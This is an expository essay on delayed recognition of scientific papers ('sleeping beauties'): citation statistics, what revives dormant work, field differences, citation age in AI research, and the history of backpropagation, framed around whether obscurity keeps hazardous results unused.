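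The 5,086 sleeping beauties are much rarer among initially ignored papers than among successful ones. More than 1.8 million papers in the collection had fewer than 20 citations. If all of these are counted as never taken up, sleeping beauties make up less than 0.3% of the combined group, or about one in 360. The rate for older papers would be somewhat higher, because some of the 1.8 million were too new in 2011 to have had much chance. Still, a computer scientist who knows that one successful paper in 35 had a slow start might badly overestimate the chance that a particular neglected paper will succeed.

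The gap between the share of ignored papers that later succeed and the share of successful papers that were once ignored depends on the relative sizes of the two groups. In Dey and colleagues' collection, ignored papers greatly outnumbered successful ones, so the two percentages are about tenfold apart. The groups were closer in size in Glänzel and colleagues' 1980 data, where about 31% of papers had no citations for five years and 25% ended up with more than 15. Of the ignored papers, 0.3% passed 15 citations, and about 0.4% of the papers that passed 15 had once been ignored.

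That 0.4% and Dey and colleagues' 2.85% differ partly because the two teams defined neglect differently. Glänzel and colleagues counted papers with no citations in five years. Dey and colleagues measured neglect relative to a paper's own later success, so a paper that became very popular could have had a fair number of early readers. They checked, and none of their sleeping beauties had more than 50 citations in its first ten years, but a paper with 40 or 50 is hardly obscure.

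However, the 178,383 papers include some that were too recent to qualify. A paper from 2005 could not have slept for ten years by 2011, but it was still counted if it had 20 citations. Excluding these papers would raise the 2.85%.

Sleeping beauties also seem to be more common among more important papers. About a quarter of them reached 100 citations, compared with fewer than 11% of all the well-cited papers, so at least 6% of the papers with 100 or more citations were sleeping beauties. This fits the view that some ideas are slow to catch on because they are unusually general or ahead of their field. The pattern may also be partly an effect of the method, because a high later peak makes the same early citations look small.

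Dey and colleagues then ran two earlier methods on their data. One labelled 169,209 papers as sleeping beauties, which is 95% of the collection and too many to fit any ordinary meaning of the term. The other labelled 38,570, and only 465 of those were among the 5,086. Researchers who use different rules can therefore disagree about which papers are sleeping beauties as well as how many there are.

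The share of papers that are ignored depends on which papers are counted. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) quotes an estimate that 44.8% of computer science papers have no citations after five years. In its own sample of computer systems papers, mostly from conferences in that area, the share was 1.5%. These figures would give a machine-learning theorist very different estimates of how likely a paper is to go unnoticed.

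An author with a hazardous result would ideally want a third figure, the chance that an ignored paper is taken up later if its idea is useful. No one can calculate it from these counts, because nobody knows how many of the papers that are still ignored contain something useful.

### What citation data miss

Takahiro Miura of the University of Tokyo compared citations with downloads and concluded that innovative papers were recognized late because readers noticed them but didn't cite them. He reported this in *Identifying the process of academic field formation via delayed recognition*, an entry in KAKEN, Japan's public database of research grants. A brief report to a funder is weak support for a general claim. If the finding holds up, however, obscurity is a less reliable safeguard, because some papers that seem neglected already have readers.

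A paper can also go uncited by chance. *Uncited papers are not unread* (2020) argues that some uncited papers are inevitable because citations come in whole numbers. If citations arrived independently, a paper expected to get two would still have about a 14% chance of getting none. That uncited paper would be no worse, and perhaps no less read, than one with the same expected count that happened to get three.

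Citation counts can also lead to the opposite mistake, which is to treat a widely used idea as neglected. People who learn a method from a textbook can use it for a whole career without citing the paper it came from. Ke and colleagues' list of the top 15 sleeping beauties includes Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a way of summarising data that has many variables. They date its awakening to 2002, when statisticians had already been using the technique for decades. The papers behind Fisher's exact test and the Kendall rank correlation coefficient, both standard tools, also have high scores.

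The 1935 Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen paper is also on the list, with an awakening in 1994. It set out a famous paradox in quantum mechanics, and its authors were not obscure. High scores like these make revival look more common than it is.

A database can make a paper look like a sleeping beauty by leaving out the journals where its readers publish. One of Glänzel and colleagues' 60 papers, a psychology journal article on how to judge whether a statistical model fits its data, seemed neglected in the Science Citation Index. But in the social sciences index, it had been cited often since 1981 and had more than 2,000 citations. Missing journals can also hide a sleeping beauty. Three of Ke and colleagues' top 15 appeared in the journal *Physical Review* but did not rank near the top in the physics data, probably because most of their later readers worked in other fields.

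Citing authors also make mistakes. Glänzel and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 138 citations to one of their own articles, most often in the page number. Automatic reference matching could miss those 25. Errors on this scale would rarely hide a strong awakening, but they could hide the single late citation that shows someone had found a forgotten paper.

The usual way of finding a prince has a similar limitation. Dey and colleagues looked for a paper that cited the sleeping beauty within three years of its awakening and that later authors most often cited alongside it. This method misses papers that spread the idea without citing the original, which can then still look neglected in the database, as nearly happened with Larry Romans's supergravity paper.

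Finally, every study stops counting at some point and misses any later awakenings. Van Raan's main search followed each paper for twenty years, so one that woke in its thirtieth year would count among the million or so physics papers that slept and did not wake. A paper that woke late within the twenty years could easily be missed too. A 1994 paper by Takeda and Shiraishi on sheets of silicon atoms slept for almost 15 years and qualified only because its citations then rose fast enough to pull up the average for the whole decade. The rates of two to four in 10,000 therefore estimate the chance that a paper wakes in its second decade, and the chance that it ever wakes must be higher.

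It is hard to tell how much higher, but late awakenings are not negligible. Of Dey and colleagues' 5,086 sleeping beauties, 518 (about a tenth) woke more than 30 years after publication, even though few computer science papers were that old in 2011. All of the top 15 on Ke and colleagues' list took more than 40 years to wake. However, Ke and colleagues also estimated that nearly 90% of papers had already peaked and then declined sharply, and they expected those papers' scores to stay the same as more data came in. A second, higher peak would change a paper's score, but that seems unlikely for most papers.

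In the published version of *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan found no decline in long sleeps, which better access to the literature might be expected to reduce. The number of physics sleeping beauties rose from about 15–20 per publication year in the early 1980s to 30–45 in the early 1990s, and adjusting for the growth in publishing did not change the general picture. However, the last of those papers came out in 1994 and slept through years when web search was only beginning to reach scientists.

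## What brings a dormant paper back into use

Most awakenings begin with a change outside the paper. Van Raan briefly explained why each of the ten most cited of the 122 physics sleeping beauties published in 1992–94 became important. In five cases, a new technology or material had made the theory useful, as quantum computers did for a 1993 paper on quantum random walks. In two others, physicists had found new evidence, for dark matter and for a very dense state of matter. Van Raan attributed none of the ten awakenings to better publicity, but he inferred the reasons from the papers' subjects and had not yet interviewed the scientists who revived them.

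The papers don't seem to have been neglected at first because they came from obscure institutions, either. MIT produced 11 of his 389 physics sleeping beauties, more than any other institution, and Cambridge produced eight.

### A new technology or material

In 1994 Takeda and Shiraishi, who worked for the Japanese telephone company NTT, published calculations showing that silicon atoms could form a honeycomb sheet one atom thick, like graphene, a single layer of graphite. Nobody had made such a sheet, which physicists now call silicene. Graphene later made sheets of this kind a busy research subject. In 2009 Cahangirov and colleagues published a study of honeycomb silicon and germanium that cited the 1994 paper. Citations to the older paper then climbed quickly, and 167 of the 238 papers that cite it also cite the 2009 study.

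The theory came back into use before anyone had good evidence that silicene could exist, since researchers first saw structures suggestive of it in 2010. John Wentworth expected practitioners to ignore theory until they saw a demonstration. In this case, other people had provided the demonstration, using graphene. An author who promises never to publish a demonstration therefore cannot stop someone else from demonstrating something related.

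One advance can also revive several papers. Graphene revived the Hummers recipe and a 1994 paper on how electrons behave in honeycomb lattices. Ke and colleagues found five papers from 1951–60 on double exchange, a theory of magnetism in certain manganese compounds, that were all revived in 1994. An author with ten papers on one neglected subject should therefore not treat them as ten separate risks. Van Raan found that theoretical sleeping beauties in physics often cite one another or share references, while application-oriented ones are mostly isolated. Someone who finds one neglected theoretical paper may therefore be able to find others through its references.

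### A use in another field

Among the 1,000 papers with the highest beauty coefficients, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. Ke and colleagues suggest that many top sleeping beauties wake when a whole community in another field discovers they are relevant. They assigned disciplines by journal, so some of these citations came from closely related fields, such as materials science papers citing physics papers.

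Wayne Zachary's 1977 anthropology paper came back into use in a distant field, network science. It described the friendships in a karate club that split in two, and hardly anyone noticed it for almost 30 years. In 2002 Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman published a method for finding communities in networks. They tested it on Zachary's club because they needed a real network whose groups were already known. Other network scientists then tested their own methods on the same club. Ke and colleagues date the paper's awakening to 2005.

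Zachary could hardly have foreseen this use. An author who considers only what colleagues might do with a result can miss the readers who will value it most. Girvan and Newman also resemble the readers who worried Steven Byrnes, because they had a specific problem and the paper's popularity didn't affect whether it would help.

In computer science, Dey and colleagues found that sleeping beauties usually propose a general method or model. They identified two ways in which such papers wake. Either someone extends the method and it becomes popular within its original sub-field, or other sub-fields find a use for it. To tell these apart, they measured how widely a paper's citations were spread after its awakening:

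H = −Σ (nᵢ / n) × log(nᵢ / n)

Here n is the total number of citations and nᵢ is the number from the i-th of 24 sub-fields. H is zero if all the citations come from one sub-field, and it rises as they spread more evenly over many.

77 papers had H = 0, and about three quarters of them dealt with natural language and speech. Another 77 scored at least 2.5, and most of these were cited in more than 20 sub-fields. One was a famous algorithm for the machine calculation of Fourier series, which break a signal into waves of different frequencies. Dey and colleagues closely studied only these two extremes, 154 of their 5,086 sleeping beauties, so their explanation is less certain for the rest.

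A clear explanation that shows readers what a method is good for may be enough to bring a dormant paper back into use, even without a breakthrough. Dey and colleagues credit a tutorial with reviving a 1973 paper on the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely sequence of hidden causes behind a series of observations. The tutorial explained a family of statistical models and applied them to speech recognition.

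### Renewed promotion by the author

In 1994 the physicist John McDonald analysed a hypothetical particle that could account for dark matter. A 2001 article by Burgess, Pospelov and ter Veldhuis, on a minimal model of the same kind, brought his paper back into use. McDonald began citing the paper in his new work a year later. In 2007, when citations were already rising, he reposted it on arXiv, an online archive of preprints. In an added note, he mentioned the recent interest in such models and pointed out that his paper contained the first detailed analysis.

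Van Raan's chronology suggests that McDonald mostly strengthened a revival that others had started, although Van Raan describes the case as a form of self-awakening. Several years passed before papers that cited the 2001 article also began citing McDonald's, so the idea was spreading through the newer article while the older one still looked neglected. Eventually, 270 of the 328 papers that cited McDonald also cited the 2001 article.

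In 1999, Matt Visser reposted his 1985 paper on extra dimensions of space. He attributed the renewed interest in it to an "explosion of activity" in a variant of the theory.

Both authors drew attention to their old work when the subject became popular, which is when an author has most to gain from claiming priority. Wentworth's proposed commitment to staying uninteresting would have required them to keep quiet then. Keeping quiet would probably have lost them some of the credit, but the ideas would have spread anyway.

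### Take-up by industry

In *Sleeping beauties cited in patents*, van Raan found that patents had cited 16% of his sleeping beauties in physics, 23% in chemistry, and 29% in engineering and computer science, compared with about 4% of all papers. The comparison is somewhat unfair because every sleeping beauty eventually became well cited, and most papers never do. Patent examiners also add references, so a citation doesn't prove that the inventor had read the paper.

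The first patent citation came 12 to 14 years after publication on average, but the delay ranged from one year to 29. Sometimes industry used a paper before other scientists did. A patent cited Birks and Li's 1992 paper on the shape of tapered optical fibres four years after publication, and other scientists took it up seven years later. A patent first cited Chandorkar and colleagues' 1993 paper on controlling electrical inverters in 2005, but its journal citations didn't rise substantially until 2010. In other cases scientists were first. Journal citations of Tassiulas and Ephremides's 1992 paper on scheduling traffic in radio networks picked up in 2003, five years before any patent cited it.

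Van Raan thinks that the patents probably triggered scientific interest in the fibre and inverter papers. The only evidence is that the patents came first, and the interest could have had other causes, since it followed five and seven years later. For an author worried about misuse, a patent matters whether or not it revived scientific interest, because it may already describe a use. In 1991 Katevenis and colleagues published a paper describing a design for a switch chip. No paper by other researchers cited it for five years, but a patent cited it after two. Other patents then cited that patent, and later ones based on the paper, hundreds of times.

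The authors had seldom taken the work to industry themselves. Among 57 patent-cited sleeping beauties from 1992–94, Van Raan found only three with an author who was also an inventor on a citing patent. In the other cases, an inventor or examiner who had not written the paper found it, sometimes while scientists were still ignoring it. These patent citations are the best evidence in the data of use that scientific citation counts miss, but they don't capture use by companies that kept their methods secret instead of patenting them.

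Van Raan also found that patents cited newer sleeping beauties sooner. The average delay fell by about five years between papers from the early 1980s and those from the early 1990s. Some of this fall may be an artefact, because a paper from 1994 had less than 20 years to receive a late first patent citation, compared with more than 30 for one from 1980.

### Two old papers combined

A neglected idea can also be a connection between papers that people already know. Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko, in *Delayed Recognition*, looked for such connections through co-citation, in which a later paper cites two earlier ones. They took about 3.4 million articles from 1985–95 and listed every pair of papers that any of them cited together, which gave some 940 million pairs. They then counted how often papers published up to 2018 cited each pair.

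Only 51,613 pairs had at least 100 co-citations, with at least 20 in their best year. Of these, 1,196 had earlier gone at least ten years averaging at most one co-citation a year and never getting more than two in a year. Delayed recognition therefore occurred in about 2% of the heavily co-cited pairs and about one in 800,000 of all pairs.

The 1,196 pairs involved 1,267 different papers, of which only 128 were individually sleeping beauties. In 27 pairs, both papers were sleeping beauties. Most of the papers had therefore found readers long before people began to cite them together. One pair, from the early 1970s, concerned the optical properties of gallium nitride, a semiconductor used in light-emitting diodes. Its co-citations peaked in the year it woke.

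Zhao and colleagues treat a co-citation as a sign that someone combined two older ideas into a new one. This standard is often too loose, because authors also cite standard papers together as background, and in about 18% of the pairs one paper already cited the other. The study also misses many late combinations. It includes only pairs that an article from 1985–95 cited together, so it leaves out any two papers that researchers first connected after 1995.

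This kind of delay makes a theoretical result harder to judge when it is published. The result may not be alarming by itself and may become useful only when someone combines it with another paper, perhaps a famous one. How many people have read either paper is a poor guide to how many have noticed the connection.

### How researchers identify a prince

The simplest way to identify what woke a sleeping beauty is to pick the first paper that cited it after its sleep. This works if nobody cited it before, but most sleeping beauties receive an occasional citation that changes nothing. Many researchers therefore look for the paper from around the time of the awakening that is most often cited together with the sleeping beauty, as Dey and colleagues did, and assume that readers learned about the older paper from the newer one.

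Applying a rule of this kind to the Scopus database for 1970–2020 yields 36,847 pairs of sleeping beauties and princes. The total includes, by design, the top 1% of highly cited papers by beauty coefficient, so it does not estimate how common awakenings are. The prince appeared about 28 years after the sleeping beauty on average, but this gap is roughly half the length of the record and shrinks when researchers shorten the record, so it is not a natural waiting time.

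The Scopus pairs also complicate the idea that distant disciplines revive dormant papers. About 29% of the pairs crossed a boundary between fields when the prince appeared, compared with 38% of randomly chosen citations. Ke and colleagues' much higher figure covers all citations to the most extreme cases, including those made long after the first important one. The two studies also drew the boundaries between fields differently. A paper from a nearby field could revive a dormant paper that other disciplines then cite heavily.

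It is often hard to reliably identify a single "prince", the paper that brings a dormant one back into use. The Scopus rule found four of ten princes that earlier studies named. Researchers also disagree about what revived Eugene Garfield's 1955 proposal for a citation index, which lay dormant for more than 40 years. Dey and colleagues credit a 1999 article by Jon Kleinberg on finding authoritative web pages, while Ke and colleagues credit Garfield's own later articles, which Kleinberg and other influential authors then cited.

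Many dormant papers may not owe their revival to any single later paper. Van Raan observed that several papers usually cite the dormant one at once, because a development is already "in the air". A 1988 paper by Dennis Dieks on quantum states received six citations in the year it was revived, and a 1989 paper on opacification received four, after each had been dormant for at least ten years.

A highly cited article mentioned Tassiulas and Ephremides's paper on radio networks in 1999, but this was too early to revive it, as very few people were working on the subject. The subject began to grow rapidly in 2003, and two more articles that would become highly cited mentioned the paper that year. Van Raan considers one of them, by Neely and colleagues, the most likely "prince", the article that brought the paper back into use.

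This weakens the idea that a single mention can end a paper's obscurity, at least for theory that few people are ready to use. It also means that once a field is ready, the absence of any particular citation offers little protection, since somebody else is likely to cite the paper soon.

### Whether anyone can predict an awakening

An author could rely on obscurity more safely if they could predict which dormant papers will come back into use. Dey and colleagues trained software to predict this from 14 facts about each computer science paper, such as its number of authors, where it appeared and which sub-fields had cited it so far. They tested it on 2,300 sleeping beauties published in 1960–80 and 2,300 other papers chosen at random from the same years.

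Using information available in 1980, the software labelled 1,426 papers as sleeping beauties. It was right about 1,046 of them, a precision of 0.73, and these made up 45% of all the real sleeping beauties (its recall). By then, papers from the 1960s had had at least a decade to collect citations, though Dey and colleagues present the result as prediction immediately after publication.

The test was also much easier than the real task, because half the papers in it were sleeping beauties. The software wrongly labelled 380 of the 2,300 other papers (16.5%) as sleeping beauties. When sleeping beauties are rare, false alarms at that rate far outnumber the correct detections. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 papers if recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same.

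| Papers tested | Sleeping beauties per 10,000 | Found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half sleeping beauties, as in the test | 5,000 | 2,274 | 826 | 73% |
| Papers with at least 20 citations | 285 | 130 | 1,605 | 7.5% |
| All computer science papers | about 25 | 11 | 1,648 | 0.7% |

The last row is the most speculative. Every paper in the test had at least 20 citations by 2011, which nobody could have known in 1980. The software wasn't tested on the far larger number of papers that almost nobody cites, and it might do better or worse on them.

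The software did better when Dey and colleagues gave it information up to 1995, finding 1,502 of the 2,300 sleeping beauties with about the same number of false alarms. But by then every paper was at least 15 years old and some had already woken, so part of the improvement came from recognising awakenings that had begun.

The most informative of the 14 facts was how widely a paper's citations were spread across sub-fields, followed by the size and type of the journal or conference that published it. A paper that nobody has cited yet has no such spread to measure. In the Scopus data, the strength of the existing links between two fields also did not help identify the citations that woke a sleeping beauty. Hu, Chen and Cui compared the shapes of papers' citation histories in *Identifying Potential Sleeping Beauties Based on Dynamic Time Warping Algorithm*, but they too started with highly cited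 work.

Such predictions offer little reassurance to an author deciding whether to publish. Dey and colleagues' software missed more than half of the future sleeping beauties in 1980, so a negative result does not show that a paper is likely to stay dormant. The same software could be more useful to someone searching for forgotten methods. In the last two rows of the table, the papers it selects are between two and three times as likely to be sleeping beauties as papers chosen at random. A searcher can tolerate many false alarms if checking each paper takes little effort.

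## How fields differ

Ignored medical papers come back into use about as often as ignored physics papers. *The occurrence of 'Sleeping Beauty' publications in medical research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) reports a search of about 7.2 million medical papers, which found 5,247 that averaged at most one citation a year for five years and then at least five a year for the next five. Another 4,281,407 were cited as little in the first five years but did not recover, so about 12 in 10,000 of the ignored papers came back into use. With the same thresholds, van Raan had found 2,355 recoveries among 2,051,175 physics papers, or about 11 in 10,000. For papers ignored for ten years, the rates in physics, chemistry and engineering were also within a factor of two of one another. A neglected paper's broad discipline is therefore a poor guide to whether it will stay neglected.

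The rate has varied at least as much over time. In *Do younger Sleeping Beauties prefer a technological prince?* (2017), van Raan and Winnink counted awakenings in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science together. About 6 in 10,000 papers from 1990 woke after a five-year sleep, compared with about 14 in 10,000 from 1998 and the same from 2007. Some of the rise may be an artefact, because the literature grew and five citations a year became easier to reach. Van Raan and Winnink suspect that better access to publications stopped the rise. Yet 782 papers from 2007, when researchers already had web search and online journals, still slept for five years before waking.

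Long sleeps became more common in medicine. Van Raan and Winnink counted 75 papers from 1980–84 that awoke after a ten-year sleep and 194 from 1998–2002, an increase faster than the growth of the medical literature. Awakenings after a five-year sleep rose faster still, from about four for every ten-year case to eight. Van Raan and Winnink attribute the change in this ratio to a decline in long sleeps, which their own counts contradict.

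### Where the most extreme cases come from

Of the 15 highest-scoring papers in Ke and colleagues' ranking, seven are from chemistry, five from physics, two from statistics and one from metallurgy. Most deal with surfaces, thin films or fine particles, such as the wetting of porous materials or the making of colloidal gold. Citations to 11 of the 15 began to rise sharply between 1997 and 2007. The ranking probably reflects what materials scientists needed in those years more than any tendency of chemists to neglect useful work.

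Ke and colleagues also found that subfields of physics, chemistry and mathematics were prominent among the top 0.1% of papers by beauty coefficient. The category that includes *Nature* and *Science* came third, so publication in a famous journal does not guarantee early attention. They concluded that some disciplines produce top sleeping beauties at higher rates than others. However, their figures are each discipline's share of the top papers, and a large discipline can have a large share even if its rate is ordinary.

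In van Raan's physics data, some fields had more sleeping beauties than their size would predict, and others had fewer. Mathematical physics accounted for 1.3% of physics papers but 7.0% of the sleeping beauties, or 27 papers instead of the five its size would predict. Particle physics had 6.0% of papers and 10.9% of sleeping beauties, while general materials science had 14.7% of papers and only 3.9% of sleeping beauties. This suggests that theoretical papers are neglected and later rediscovered more often than applied ones. But atmospheric science, with 0.4% of papers and 4.9% of sleeping beauties, doesn't fit the pattern, and van Raan cautioned against firm conclusions from such small numbers.

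### Theory and machine learning within computer science

Theory also stands out in computer science. Dey and colleagues calculated what share of all papers in each subfield became sleeping beauties.

| Subfield | Papers that became sleeping beauties | Share of all sleeping beauties |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and theory | 0.69% | 31.7% |
| Scientific computing | 0.60% | 19.0% |
| Information retrieval | 0.31% | 2.9% |
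| Natural language and speech | 0.27% | 9.8% |
| Data mining | 0.27% | 3.1% |
| Machine learning and pattern recognition | 0.23% | 5.1% |
| Artificial intelligence | 0.21% | 12.6% |
| Networks and communications | 0.15% | 6.5% |
| Hardware and architecture | 0.13% | 3.9% |
| Software engineering | 0.12% | 3.7% |

A paper on algorithms and theory was about three times as likely to become a sleeping beauty as one on machine learning. Part of the gap may come from the age of the papers, because Dey and colleagues did not adjust for papers too recent to qualify. A subfield with many recent papers would therefore have a low rate. Subfield labels can also be misleading. Their examples from natural language and speech include a paper on hearing in people with damaged cochleas and another on which consonants listeners confuse in noise, neither of which has much to do with language models.

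A theory of how neural networks learn could belong under either machine learning or algorithms and theory. An author who wants such a paper to stay obscure should use the higher of the two fields' rates.

Dey and colleagues think that theory papers often go largely uncited for years because other subfields find uses for their algorithms much later. A general algorithm doesn't depend on a particular task, so it can become useful decades later, when a suitable task appears. A hardware design competes with newer designs, and after ten years few engineers need it. The eventual users of an algorithm may also work in subfields where researchers never read the journal that published it. Once they find it, citations can come from several subfields at once.

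The evidence that theory attracts wider use is good but not overwhelming. Algorithms and theory made up 32% of all sleeping beauties but only 4% of those with citations from a single subfield, so theory papers are rarely cited from only one subfield. However, they made up only 19% of the most widely cited group, while data mining made up 16% of that group and only 3% of all sleeping beauties. Theory papers also don't seem to sleep unusually long. Algorithms and scientific computing together made up 51% of the papers that woke after more than 30 years, the same as their share of all sleeping beauties.

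A 2023 study by Hu and colleagues labelled a fixed percentage of highly cited AI papers as sleeping beauties, so it does not measure how common they are in AI. They took the 5,245 most cited of 524,599 AI papers from 1990–2010 and compared each paper's citation history with that of Einstein's 1905 paper on Brownian motion, which drew little attention for 65 years. They used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the time axis to align two curves before measuring how far apart they are. They labelled the closest 1%, or 52 papers, as sleeping beauties, and reported that the closest 5% contained 262 papers.

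Because these percentages were chosen rather than measured, the same procedure would select 52 papers from any set of 5,245, even if all of them had been popular from the start. The procedure also leaves out the ignored papers, which are needed to estimate the chance of waking.

### Where the later use comes from

Van Raan found that 53% of sleeping beauties in physics are application-oriented. He counted a paper as application-oriented if its journal belonged to at least one applied category, such as materials science or electrical engineering. In his first results for chemistry, the share was about 70%. He treated all engineering and computer science papers as application-oriented by definition.

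These shares show that neglect is common outside "blue skies" research, but not that applied papers are more likely to become sleeping beauties. Showing that would require a comparison with the share of applied papers among ordinary physics papers, and both applied physics and materials science supplied fewer sleeping beauties than their size would predict. Companies also produce sleeping beauties. The drug company Upjohn was the leading source in chemistry, and IBM led in engineering and computer science, while no company had more than one in physics.

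A journal's category can also obscure a paper's practical use. Takeda and Shiraishi published their silicene calculations in a leading journal of basic physics, but van Raan considered the work application-oriented because it was relevant to semiconductors. Authors can't assume that only theorists will read a theoretical journal.

Patent citations measure use more directly, and their frequency differs between fields. *Sleeping beauties cited in patents* reports that patents cite 35% of chemistry sleeping beauties (92 of 265 papers), more than double the share in physics. In medicine, *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research Technological Relevance, High Scientific Impact* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) reports patent citations to 19% of the papers that had slept for ten years and 13% of those that had slept for five. Almost half of the patent-cited papers in the five-year group were first cited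 in a patent while scientists were still ignoring them.

### How far back researchers read

An old paper is more likely to resurface in a field whose researchers read old papers. In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) measured the age of the references in about 300,000 arXiv papers. NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Nguyen and Eger averaged the age of the references in each paper, then averaged those figures over all papers from the same year.

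| arXiv category | Mean reference age in 2013 (years) | Mean reference age in 2022 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 17.6 | 7.2 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Natural language processing | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| High-energy physics (phenomenology) | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| Analysis of partial differential equations | 14.9 | 17.2 |

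Across the four AI categories, the average reference age fell from above 12 years to below seven. The starting figure is somewhat inflated because the artificial intelligence category seems to have had an unusual batch of papers in 2013. It had 1,383 papers that year and only 663 in 2014, when its mean reference age dropped to 12.2. Without that category, the average for the other three fell from 10.5 years to 6.6. Most of the fall came before 2020, and the figures have been nearly flat since. In mathematics, physics and algorithms, researchers were citing slightly older work by the end of the period.

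Nguyen and Eger attribute the pattern to rapid growth. When a field expands quickly, most of its literature is recent, so its references tend to be recent too. Suppose output grows continuously at a rate g per year and authors choose references at random from everything in the field so far. The mean age of a reference is then 1/g years. Machine-learning submissions to arXiv rose from 696 in 2013 to 13,754 in 2022, so g was about 0.33 and random choice would give a mean age of three years. The actual mean was 7.6 years. The comparison is crude, because authors also cite other fields and some of the growth came from researchers who had not previously used arXiv. But it shows that reference age can fall a lot without any loss of interest in old work.

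In *Citation Amnesia* (2024), Wahle, Ruas and colleagues doubt that growth in the number of papers is the main cause. They sampled papers from 20 fields in OpenAlex, a much larger database, with data up to 2023. The share of citations to work more than ten years old had recently fallen in many fields, including mathematics, and most steeply in NLP. Mean reference age still declined when they divided it by the logarithm of the number of papers in the field that year.

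That adjustment is a weak test of Nguyen and Eger's explanation, which depends on how fast a field grows, not how big it is. Data from computer science as a whole provide a stronger objection. The number of papers and the age of their references rose together between 2000 and 2010 (correlation 0.62) but moved in opposite directions in the following decade (correlation −0.54), so growth alone can't explain both patterns. Wahle and colleagues suggest that reviewers who favour recent references, pressure to publish and the spread of preprints also contributed.

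Old AI papers may be getting more attention in total even as their share of references shrinks. In Nguyen and Eger's data, the proportion of references at least ten years old fell by about three quarters in the AI categories, while the number of papers rose almost 13-fold. If reference lists stayed the same length, AI researchers cited old work about three times as often in 2022 as in 2013. Many of those citations probably went to famous papers, so the increase is only a slight concern for an author counting on obscurity.

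AI researchers may also keep citing theory from outside their field for longer. Wahle and colleagues report that NLP papers cite engineering work that is about four years old on average, but mathematics and linguistics papers that are about 13 years old. Researchers seem willing to look further back for a theorem than for a benchmark result.

The figures on reference age could mean that AI researchers look back less, so old work stays forgotten. They could also mean that a fast-moving field abandons ideas before anyone has tested them properly, which would leave more usable work behind. Both may be true, in which case obscurity would hide a paper fairly well from ordinary researchers but poorly from someone who deliberately searches the old literature. The figures are direct evidence that researchers look back less, though the field's growth accounts for at least part of the pattern. They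 can't show how much good work went uncited.

Counts of awakenings among recent AI papers would help, but they take a long time to collect. A paper from 2015 that sleeps for ten years will not complete a five-year awake period until the end of 2029. Dey and colleagues' rate for machine learning covers papers from 2001 or earlier, before the field grew rapidly.

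## Old ideas that came back in machine learning

Several methods behind current AI systems went largely unused for five to forty years after someone first described them. Obscurity hid the original papers fairly well, but it didn't stop the ideas from returning, because the people who brought back a truly obscure idea had usually worked it out for themselves and heard about the original later.

### Backpropagation

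A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a program has to find out how the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly. Backpropagation finds this for every weight with one ordinary run and one pass backwards through the calculation. Adjusting one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take n + 1 runs for n weights.

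The backward pass starts at the error and works towards the inputs. For each intermediate result j, it computes ūⱼ, the effect that a small change in j would have on the error:

ūⱼ = Σ ūᵢ dᵢⱼ

The sum covers every later result i that uses j directly, and dᵢⱼ is how much i changes for a small change in j. The program already has each ūᵢ because it works backwards. Griewank (2012) explained in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* that the whole procedure takes a small multiple of the computation needed for one ordinary run, however many weights there are. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English, had 18,629 weights. Adjusting them one at a time would have taken 18,630 runs for every small step of learning.

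Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described the general method behind backpropagation in his 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors. The thesis was in Finnish and, according to the survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), did not mention neural networks. Linnainmaa published some of the results in English in 1976, but he did not promote them as an efficient way to compute gradients, which training a network requires. The online history *backstory of backpropagation* found almost no citations of the thesis before the 2010s.

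Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out backpropagation around 1971 with neural networks in mind. His committee doubted it would work and later told him it was too trivial for a Harvard thesis. He asked Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, for support. Minsky refused because biologists described neurons as switches that are either on or off, while backpropagation needs neurons that respond smoothly. Werbos got his doctorate in 1974 by using the method to fit a model of nationalism. By then he had also built it into a statistics program that anyone at MIT could use.

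In 1975 Werbos gave a copy of his thesis, "Beyond Regression: New Tools for Prediction and Analysis in the Behavioral Sciences", to Laveen Kanal, who worked on pattern recognition. It soon got buried under other papers on Kanal's desk. Kanal later wondered whether a title that mentioned training multilayer neural networks would have caught his attention. A 1978 journal article praised the method but, for lack of space, left out the appendix on how to use it.

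The psychologist David Rumelhart became interested in neural networks in 1979. He and two colleagues, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton, set out to read everything they could find about them. Rumelhart already knew he needed a way to train networks with more than one layer. He did not find the work of Linnainmaa or Werbos, or a related method that Shun-ichi Amari had published in the 1960s, so he derived backpropagation himself in 1982.

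Rumelhart's failed search is unusually good evidence that obscurity can hide a paper from someone who wants exactly what is in it. He fits Steven Byrnes's description of a pioneer who knows what is missing. But he solved the problem on his own only about three years after first taking an interest in the field.

Hearing about backpropagation did not convince people either. Hinton told Rumelhart that it would get stuck on poor solutions, and spent more than a year on a rival method called the Boltzmann machine. In 1983 Rumelhart had slides ready for a talk on backpropagation but chose another topic at the last minute. Terrence Sejnowski tried the method that year and found it about ten times faster than the Boltzmann machine. When Hinton asked his research group for a volunteer to program it, all ten students refused, so he programmed it himself in a weekend. Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams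 published a demonstration in *Nature* in 1986, and the method became popular.

These events closely fit John Wentworth's claim that practitioners ignore theory until someone demonstrates it. Even the inventor and his closest collaborators ignored the idea for a while.

People in other fields kept inventing the method too. Griewank's list includes a chemical engineer in the mid-1960s, circuit designers, a student of compilers in 1980 and Griewank himself in 1987. A colleague had challenged him to name a function whose gradient could not be calculated with about as much computation as the function itself. He telephoned Linnainmaa, whose work had attracted little interest until then, only after solving this. So many people invented the method that hiding any one of these papers would have made little difference.

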